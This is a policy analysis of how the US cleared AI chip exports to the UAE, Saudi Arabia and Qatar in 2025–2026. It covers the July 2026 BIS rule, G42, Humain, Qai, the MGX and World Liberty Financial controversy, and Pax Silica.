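Outsiders could not judge the deal at the time. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed crucial details of its Gulf deals, and perhaps had not settled them. CEPA could not tell whether Trump would keep Biden's conditions on G42, and doubted that BIS had the staff or money to enforce any conditions.

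Even under the framework, exporters needed a license from BIS for every order of AI chips, because the UAE was still in Country Group D:4.

### Stargate UAE

A week after Trump's visit, OpenAI announced the campus's best-known project, a 1-gigawatt data center cluster called Stargate UAE. Its partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, to start running in 2026.

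The project came with nationwide access to ChatGPT, and OpenAI said the site could also provide computing power to places within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The UAE has only about 11 million people, so most of a gigawatt would probably serve customers elsewhere. US officials were therefore deciding whether to let the UAE become a regional supplier of AI, a larger decision than letting it modernize its own ministries.

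Abu Dhabi's permit-checking project uses OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE, but it needs very little power, so it isn't evidence that the first 200 megawatts are finished.

### Waiting for the chips

G42 waited six months for its first approval. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could now move "from planning into execution" (AI Spectrum India, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

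How large an approval was this? A GB300 has at least twice the H200's TPP of about 15,800. If G42 took all 35,000 chips, their combined TPP would be at least:

35,000 × 2 × 15,800 = 1.1 billion

The standard cap in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the UAE to 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) over the three years through the end of 2027. A single approval under Trump could have exceeded that total.

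The 35,000 chips were still few compared with the plans for the campus. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts, they need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the power for the first stage of Stargate UAE. G42 would have had to keep applying to BIS for licenses, and each application would have given US officials a chance to ask how G42 was using the chips it already had.

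Approval did not guarantee quick delivery either. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes chip exports as stalled before the July rule.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, in what the US government calls Operation Epic Fury. The war hurt the Gulf's AI plans because Iranian strikes affected construction, but it also strengthened the UAE's case with the US government. BIS later wrote that the country had played "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the operation, but didn't say what the UAE had done. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the July rule as a reward for military help.

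The war probably explains the timing better than it explains the policy. The Trump administration had agreed to supply the UAE nine months before the first strike on Iran, and had approved G42's chips three months before it. But the 2025 approval involved licenses and conditions. After the war began, the administration stopped requiring licenses for its preferred buyers and treated the Emirati armed forces the same as the ministries.

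### What changed on July 10

The new rule took effect on July 10, 2026, four days before its official publication. BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. It classified the rule as "not significant" under the executive order on regulatory review.

Much of the change is unrelated to AI. Before July, for example, an exporter could not use the license exception for temporary exports to display certain drones at an Emirati defense show. The UAE also gained access to the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception, which lets exporters send sensitive goods to trusted countries if they meet certain conditions and keep records. STA covers some military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticizes press coverage that described all these goods as license-free. The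 license requirements remain, but more shipments can now qualify for an exception.

When the UAE moved to A:5, BIS kept its license requirement for AI chips there, although it was not enforcing that requirement for buyers in other A:5 countries unless they had a Chinese parent company. BIS then exempted a list of approved entities, which need neither a license nor a license exception, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). A private company in Abu Dhabi that is not on the list is therefore still subject to the requirement, unlike a similar company in Norway, which is also in A:5.

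BIS approved these buyers:

| Approved buyers | AI chips without a license | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Unlike G42, the American companies can use STA to bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers. BIS seems to trust an American operator in the UAE somewhat more than G42, the Emirati company it has been negotiating with for years. It also trusts the Emirati army more than G42, at least on paper, since the army's approval is broader and has no end date.

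The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the government's contractors and grantees. This matters because the Emirati state does much of its business through companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters to check carefully whether a shipment needs a license, because G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list.

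### Why Anthropic is not on the list

BIS did not explain why it chose these eight American companies or why it left out Anthropic. The omission looks suspicious because Commerce had lifted its export controls on two of Anthropic's models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), only ten days before BIS issued the Emirati list, and Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon.

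Anthropic may instead be missing from the list because it didn't ask to be included. The list is for companies that will receive chips in the UAE, and Anthropic had said that it was looking at data centers in "other democratic countries". Nvidia and Cisco, which are partners in Stargate UAE, are missing too, presumably because they supply the equipment and don't expect to be its final users. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials excluded Anthropic or whether it had no use for the approval.

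Anthropic's absence from the list has had little practical effect so far, because Microsoft is on the list and already offers Anthropic's models from its chips in the UAE. The absence would matter if Anthropic wanted to own a data center there.

### Joining the list

A company that wants approval asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS must tell the company the result within another five days and, if it was approved, start adding it to the list. An American company's approval automatically covers its subsidiaries.

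Unlike the usual license review, this procedure doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to consult the Departments of Defense or Energy. Yet an approval is worth far more than a license, because it lets a company keep ordering, whereas a license covers only a particular export.

Outsiders can learn more from this procedure than from ordinary licensing because BIS publishes the names of approved buyers. A company that BIS turns down can still keep the refusal private.

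MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, is not an approved entity, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications that involve it, for both chips and servers. This promise is a single sentence in the rule's introduction, and BIS did not add it to the regulation. The word "involve" is broad and might cover a data center that MGX only helps to finance, as well as chips that MGX buys.

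### Four buyers in Abu Dhabi

Suppose four customers in Abu Dhabi each order 10,000 H200 chips from an American exporter under the July rule.

| Buyer | Approved? | License needed? | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | Yes | No | Import the chips and run them itself |
| G42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No | Import the chips and rent them out, within limits |
| State-owned oil company, not on the list | No | Yes | Apply for a license, or ask to join the list |
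| Local branch of a Chinese company | No | Yes | Apply for a license, with a presumption of denial |

The interior ministry can order chips most easily, provided that it receives and uses them itself. If it hires a state-owned company to own and run the data center, that company becomes the final recipient and needs a license. The ministry could avoid this requirement by hiring G42 or Microsoft instead. Because the ministry itself needs no license, it files no application in which BIS could ask whether it will use the chips to watch dissidents.

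G42 can import its 10,000 chips but can't pass them on freely. The license exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. If an unapproved oil company orders chips through G42 and installs them at its own headquarters, the exporter still needs a license.

The oil company could probably still rent time on chips that stay in G42's data center, because BIS has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. For many state-owned companies, renting would be quicker than applying for a license, and it would bring G42 more business. The list may therefore affect which Emirati companies can use American chips less than it affects which companies they must rent them from.

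The Chinese branch does not benefit from the UAE's move to A:5 because it fails the headquarters rule that Wise explains. It could try to rent from G42, but approved buyers must still follow the EAR's restrictions on end uses. If G42 rents Chinese companies more computing power than the November rule's threshold, its license-free status no longer covers the chips that supply that power.

The third row has a legal complication. For less powerful AI chips, BIS wrote the UAE's license requirement into the regulation. For more powerful ones, including the H200, it explained in the rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing the requirement, as Baker McKenzie points out. But that was the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in November. BIS almost certainly did not mean to free every unlisted Emirati company from the requirement, but an exporter should still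 check how the current text covers them before relying on the July explanation.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS first cited defense ties, writing that the United States and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. The Biden administration had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, before the war with Iran. BIS also cited commercial ties. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

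That last number is open to some doubt because it is close to the $1.4 trillion that the UAE promised to invest, and BIS did not say whether it was counting money already spent or still to come. Those would be very different reasons for a permanent change in export rules.

The remaining reason was the UAE's own export controls. BIS described the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and said that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. This reason is the most relevant to chips, but BIS supported it with the least detail. It gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, and it did not mention the smuggling reports of 2025.

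BIS also left China out of the rule's introduction, though China had been the main American worry about G42. BIS did not mention Huawei, G42's promise to remove Chinese equipment, or whether anyone had confirmed that G42 kept that promise. Nor did it mention the UAE's form of government, its human rights record, or the accusations that the country armed a Sudanese militia. Officials may have discussed these subjects in private, and an agency explaining a favor to a partner has little reason to list the partner's faults, but BIS could have published the same explanation if the UAE had jailed many more critics.

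BIS estimated that it would receive about 50 fewer license applications a year across all kinds of products, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Reviewing another 50 applications a year would not have been a great burden on the US government, so cutting paperwork can't have been the main purpose.

### What the United States got in return

Leber and colleagues object that the administration relaxed its controls substantially without making clear what the United States got in return. Supporters could point to the war, the trade and the investment, but the UAE had done or promised all of these before July. A government that relaxes its rules to reward past help has less to bargain with afterward, unless it also obtained new commitments in private.

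American companies benefit most clearly. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes the revenue opportunities for US technology firms. Eight of them can now build in the UAE with cheap energy and Emirati capital, without waiting for BIS. Whether the United States as a whole benefits depends partly on where the chips would otherwise have gone. If American data centers are short of chips, sending them to Abu Dhabi makes the shortage worse.

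BIS says license-free access will not compromise the construction of data centers in the United States, but the rule contains nothing to ensure this. Companies selling H200s to China must show that American customers won't face shortages, but exporters to G42 don't have to.

Another worry is that American AI could come to depend on the region. If OpenAI and others serve customers across half the world from Abu Dhabi, an Iranian missile or a dispute with the Emirati government could interrupt the service. The war made the danger of a missile strike concrete. Developers could move ordinary chatbot traffic to other data centers if those had room, but a site used to train a new model would be harder to replace. One gigawatt of capacity would probably not make American AI dependent on the UAE, but five might, particularly if Emirati funds were also paying for data centers in the United States.

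In July, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the rule would improve security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). His company gained more from the rule than almost any other, but his claim has some merit. A short list of large buyers is easier to watch than hundreds of small ones, and smugglers have mostly relied on obscure companies. The claim would be more convincing if BIS had published the requirements buyers must meet to stay on the list.

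### World Liberty Financial

The sentence about MGX caused the most political trouble, because MGX had done business with World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the President's family. World Liberty Financial issues the stablecoin USD1, a digital token that it promises to exchange for one dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports.

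The choice of token was valuable to World Liberty. A stablecoin issuer receives real dollars for its tokens and usually keeps the interest on them until someone cashes the tokens in. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn:

$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

MGX could presumably have paid in ordinary dollars or with a competitor's token, and the Trump family's company would then have earned nothing.

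The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct connection in early 2026. It said a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty, a Trump family business, for $500 million, days before Trump took office in January 2025. Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and the UAE's main AI company, G42, was seeking American chips at the time.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the July rule the day it appeared and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and the possible risks to national security. The White House has denied that Trump's family businesses create a conflict of interest and says that his children manage his assets.

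Nobody has shown that the payments bought the rule, and officials could have written a very similar one even if they had never heard of World Liberty. The administration had strong reasons to favor the UAE that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, and American technology companies wanted the same result. The administration also approved chips for Saudi Arabia.

The treatment of MGX is harder to explain by the reasons BIS gave, because they concern the UAE as a country and would support favorable review for any reputable Emirati company. BIS promised favorable review only to MGX and did not say why. There may be an innocent reason, such as MGX's role in financing data centers that the US government wants built. Lutnick could easily state it, which would answer the narrowest and most reasonable part of Warren's complaint. The larger problem would remain, because a president's family could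 still profit from a foreign buyer while his government decides what that buyer may have.

### G42's deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply again through the 30-day procedure. It did not define "US company", but the Federal Register notice lists Emirati companies separately from those with American headquarters, which suggests that G42 would have to move its head office and not merely register a subsidiary in Delaware.

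Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to US investors. In early September it was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Microsoft and Silver Lake already own shares in G42, and Sheikh Tahnoon is still its chairman, so new American investors would not by themselves make the company American.

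G42 might gain more from becoming a US company now than it would have in July, because the November rule exempts US companies from the new license requirement in Singapore and four other countries. According to BIS's summary, the exemption covers companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. G42 might therefore qualify if it were based in Texas, even if Emirati state investors and the royal family still controlled it. BIS would have to decide whether to accept that, since it asks about headquarters to find out which government a company answers to.

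The deadline gives Commerce some leverage over G42 until April, because officials could ask for customer lists or an independent audit before renewing the approval. The approval for the Emirati ministries and armed forces has no such deadline. To withdraw it, BIS would have to change the rule again, which would offend a military partner.

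## How Saudi Arabia and Qatar were cleared

Saudi Arabia got its first large chip approval on the same day as the UAE, for the same number of chips. A year later, Emirati ministries could import AI chips without a license, while Saudi buyers still needed one. Qatar waited longer than either country, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department promised Qatar more than eight times as many chips as it had approved for the Saudi company Humain.

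### The approval of November 19, 2025

Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was in Washington that week for the first time since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). He and President Trump spoke at an investment forum on November 19. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, each approval was worth roughly $1 billion.

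The word "equivalent" presumably lets Humain buy a different mix, such as a larger number of weaker chips. Commerce published no method for calculating how many chips of one type are equivalent to a given number of another.

The US Department of Commerce said the approvals would promote American dominance in AI and followed partnership agreements with both countries. It gave no reason specific to G42 or Humain. G42 had spent about two years cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers, while Humain was six months old and had almost no record. Since both companies got the same number of chips, relations between the governments probably mattered more than what either company had done.

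Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, as Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, recounts. The approval covered only a small part of them:

35,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.058

The 6 percent figure is somewhat misleading because Humain planned to spread the purchases over three years and put some of the chips in the United States, according to Middle East AI News. Chips that stay in the United States need no export license. If half the chips stayed, the approval would cover about 12 percent of the rest.

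Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the xAI project would need about:

0.5 × 500,000 = 250,000 chips

Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts. That takes about 25,000 chips, and Humain's approval could cover those and 10,000 more. But Amazon (2025) announced at the same forum that it and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, some from Nvidia and some of Amazon's own design. Most of what the companies announced that day therefore still needed approval.

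### What Humain has received and built

On December 29, 40 days after the approval, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced that the first chips had arrived, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The article doesn't give the number of chips.

Humain had planned to open its first data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam, in the second quarter of 2026 (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia's Humain to launch data centers with US chips*, 2025). Around the start of September, it announced at a technology conference in Riyadh that its AI infrastructure was operational (Dent, *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, 2026). Even if the infrastructure only began running then, the delay was short for a region at war, where Iran had struck data centers.

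The operating capacity still seems small. Humain runs a cluster of recent Nvidia chips for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, and Middle East AI News describes that cluster as a small fraction of what the company has committed to build.

In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Installation is due to begin by the end of the year, and the large deployments are due to start in mid-2027. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer could be xAI, whose first phase is also 50 megawatts, or Amazon, which agreed in September to set up a 50-megawatt site with Humain.

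Humain could buy these 27,000 chips under its existing approval only if it had used fewer than 8,000 of the 35,000 allowed. Neither Humain nor Commerce has said how many Humain has used. BIS may have granted further licenses privately, but no larger Saudi approval has become public. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (December 1, 2026) still gave 35,000 as the Saudi figure.

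### Saudi Arabia's American and Chinese suppliers

Among the leading American model developers, xAI appears to have the closest public relationship with the Saudi state. Its agreement with Humain provides for its Grok models to be used across the country. Humain also plans to build Grok into Humain One, its platform for AI agents, and offer it to government bodies and companies, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. OpenAI has not announced a comparable agreement with Saudi Arabia, and Anthropic once turned down Saudi investment, but both companies' models are available in the country.

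Other American companies mostly provide computing power or software. Amazon is Humain's preferred AI partner, and Microsoft is adding Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM, to its own products. Cisco and the chip maker AMD plan a gigawatt of capacity with Humain by 2030, and Together AI plans a 250-megawatt data center. Dent, a former director of Gulf policy at the Pentagon, says most of Humain's partners are American and concludes that Saudi Arabia clearly prefers US technology.

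Dent also lists several new deals with Chinese companies. The Saudi telecom company Mobily is to build cloud infrastructure with BytePlus, which is owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. Another contract is with Tencent's cloud business. A new Arabic-language AI model also uses a Chinese platform. According to a news report she links to, Humain made the model and the platform belongs to the Chinese developer MiniMax.

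US officials pressured G42 over Chinese hardware, but they have made no comparable public demand of Humain about Chinese models. The headquarters rule covers American AI chips sold to BytePlus, but it doesn't stop Humain from running a Chinese model on chips it already has.

### Saudi Arabia's export status

Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so exporters need a license to send AI chips there. It did not have the UAE's A:5 status in September 2026, according to an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026). According to the same analysis, Humain is seeking outside investors, and possibly an American majority, partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

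Humain has since moved further from American majority ownership. Saudi Aramco bought a 49 percent stake in November, after which two owners controlled by the Saudi state held the whole company. For Americans to hold a majority now, one or both of those owners would have to sell shares, or Humain would have to issue a very large number of new ones.

American ownership alone would not remove the license requirement either, because the requirement depends on where the chips are going. Even Microsoft needs a license to put AI chips in Saudi Arabia. BIS would have to create an exemption, as it did for chosen buyers in the UAE.

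Dent recommends moving toward such treatment in stages. The United States would expand Saudi access only if it could monitor how buyers used the technology, and if buyers met cybersecurity standards and accepted enforceable limits on Chinese access. She would also link AI to talks on arms sales, missile defense and civil nuclear power. This would give US negotiators more to trade, but unrelated disputes could delay chip licenses.

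### The Qatar agreement

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Qai, the state's AI company, may receive up to 100,000. The other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's current name for AI.)

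This is a promise to approve exports. It doesn't move Qatar out of Country Group D:4, so exporters presumably still need licenses, but they can expect to get them if they stay within the limits and meet the conditions. Because each group of buyers has its own limit, Qai apparently can't claim the American companies' share if those companies build less than planned.

Dow Jones reported that the 200,000 chips would go to data centers "owned by" American companies, but Commerce wrote "operated by". Commerce's wording would allow a Qatari fund to own the building, and perhaps the chips, as long as an American company ran the site. The American company would still have day-to-day control but would own less of what it was protecting.

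The announcement does not name a type of chip. Humain's limit is in GB300 equivalents, so buying more powerful chips would use it up faster. If Qatar's limit is a simple count, Qai could wait for better chips and get much more computing power from the same 100,000. Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which implies at least:

$20 billion ÷ 300,000 = about $67,000 per chip

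This is more than twice the roughly $30,000 price of a GB300, so Commerce may expect Qatar to buy newer and more expensive chips, or it may be counting the price of whole servers.

The conditions cover customer checks and both physical and remote access to the chips, and BIS is to monitor compliance. Commerce calls the requirements "rigorous" but doesn't publish the details, as in the Saudi and Emirati cases.

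The department's reasons are largely economic. It says the deal will increase American exports and support manufacturing, and notes that the United States had a $2.4 billion trade surplus with Qatar in 2025. It also mentions a history of security cooperation and an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion", which President Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025. That sum is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so much of it must be years away and may never arrive.

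Within days, Qatar and the United States signed two more agreements at a regular meeting in Washington. One covers critical minerals. The other is an AI partnership meant to ease access to advanced technology and encourage investment in both directions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). US officials may have timed the chip announcement for that meeting, much as they had announced the Saudi approval during the crown prince's visit.

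The deal also came during a crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month and later returned. On November 18, Hancock reported concern in the Gulf that the crisis would make US officials more reluctant to approve exports. Commerce announced the Qatar deal five days later. Members of Congress were still trying to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, so later approvals were still at risk.

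### Pax Silica

Qatar and the UAE belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Saudi Arabia does not appear to be a member. The State Department launched the group in December 2025 with seven signatories, and it had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The founders were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By June 2026 Qatar and the UAE had joined, along with India, Germany, Norway and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

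Pax Silica members sign a declaration on strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security. In return, the United States offers to help them buy American AI products. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes this help as "concierge" services. The National reports that in June 2026 the State Department also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed members' shipments of AI equipment through Panama.

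The Atlantic Council thinks the United States chooses members mainly for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and money. At least three members have promised funding through their sovereign wealth funds. Saudi Arabia also has energy and money, so this doesn't explain why it isn't a member.

On November 15, 2026, ten members, including the UAE and Qatar, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It also proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security.

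Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore helped found the group and signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The next day, BIS announced that exporters would need a license to send AI chips there, because it considered the risk of diversion too high. Membership isn't necessary either, since Humain got its approval three weeks before the group existed.

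Membership in Pax Silica might still help a country that US officials are undecided about. Jacob Helberg, who runs the group, says his department takes part in reviewing every license for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Qatar got its chip deal eight days after it signed the San Francisco Declaration. But it had belonged to Pax Silica since at least June, and the Commerce Department's announcement doesn't mention the group. Good relations with the Trump administration could easily have led to both the membership and the chip deal.

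### The three Gulf states compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Approved buyers need no license since July 2026 | License required; Commerce approved one buyer in November 2025 | Commerce promised to authorize exports through 2028 |
| Chip numbers | 35,000 for G42 in 2025; no announced limit since July 2026 | 35,000 for Humain | 300,000 |
| Share under US operators | None set, but eight American companies are approved | None announced | Up to 200,000 chips, or two-thirds |
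| Named state buyer | G42 and its cloud company Core42, government agencies, armed forces | Humain | Qai, up to 100,000 chips |
| Published conditions | Security and reporting in 2025, without details; G42's approval ends in April 2027 | Security and reporting, without details | Physical and remote access, customer checks, without details |
| Stated reasons | Defense ties, trade, investment, the UAE's own export controls | American AI leadership, the US-Saudi AI agreement | Exports, investment, trade surplus, security cooperation |

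In all three countries, US officials approved a national AI company that the state owns or strongly influences. All three relationships also involve money for the United States. The UAE and Qatar each promised more than $1 trillion in investment or business, and Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to install some of its chips in American data centers. None of the published reasons for the approvals concerns how the country is governed or treats its critics, even though Saudi Arabia has a record of spying on dissidents abroad.

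The stated security reasons are less consistent. BIS praised the UAE for opposing Iran and Hamas, but Qatar hosted Hamas's political leaders for years. Qatar also has the largest American military base in the Middle East, which may be what Commerce meant by security cooperation. Each explanation seems to describe how that particular partner was useful, so other governments can't tell from these explanations what they would have to do to qualify.

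Approved buyers in the UAE have the most secure access, because BIS would have to change a regulation to take it away. Qatar has a large allowance with an end date. Humain is least able to plan ahead, since it must return to BIS for approval once it has used up its allowance of 35,000 chips.

Qatar's figure of 300,000 chips is larger than Saudi Arabia's partly because it includes chips for American companies, while the Saudi figure covers only Humain. Amazon or Microsoft may hold separate, unannounced licenses for Saudi sites. Of the two state companies, Qatar's Qai is allowed to buy almost three times as many chips as Saudi Arabia's Humain.

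Qatar's chip allowance is very large for a country of about three million people. It comes to one chip for every ten residents, compared with one for every thousand in Saudi Arabia. Most of the computing power in Qatar will almost certainly serve customers in other countries.

It is unclear why Saudi Arabia has fallen behind. Its deals with Chinese technology companies may have worried US officials, but Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were also operating in the UAE when that country agreed to its framework with President Trump. The UAE's help in the Iran war explains its promotion better than it explains Qatar's larger allowance. Humain may also have been slow to apply for more chips because it was still building data centers for them.

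### Chips as diplomacy

Soliman makes the main argument for these sales, which he calls "compute diplomacy". He thinks the United States and China are in a long contest over total computing power, and that the United States needs its partners' data centers to stay ahead. Gulf sites would let American companies serve Asia and Africa from places the US government had approved. Gulf states that built on American chips would also stay tied to American technology as they grew.

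The argument about total computing power depends on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. If American companies have chips but not enough electricity to run them, Gulf data centers add capacity. If chips are in short supply, sending 300,000 of them to Qatar moves computing power without adding any. Who uses the chips also matters. Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will be in data centers run by American companies, and most of Humain's next 84 megawatts is for an American customer. Qai's 100,000 chips help the United States compete with China only if Qai uses them in ways that serve American interests.

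Critics mainly object that the United States is giving up control for too little in return, an argument Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made about the UAE. The objection is weaker for Saudi Arabia, because Humain needs further approvals and US officials can attach new demands to each one. Commerce has already agreed to the total for Qatar, so it has less to offer in any negotiation before 2029.

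American chips also may not keep a country loyal to American technology. Humain reportedly built an Arabic model on a Chinese platform within a year of its first Nvidia delivery. Dent, who supports more sales, warns that US technology could spread Chinese models and practices. She proposes making each stage of access depend on the buyer's conduct. BIS could do that with Humain under the existing rules by checking how the company used its first 35,000 chips before approving more.
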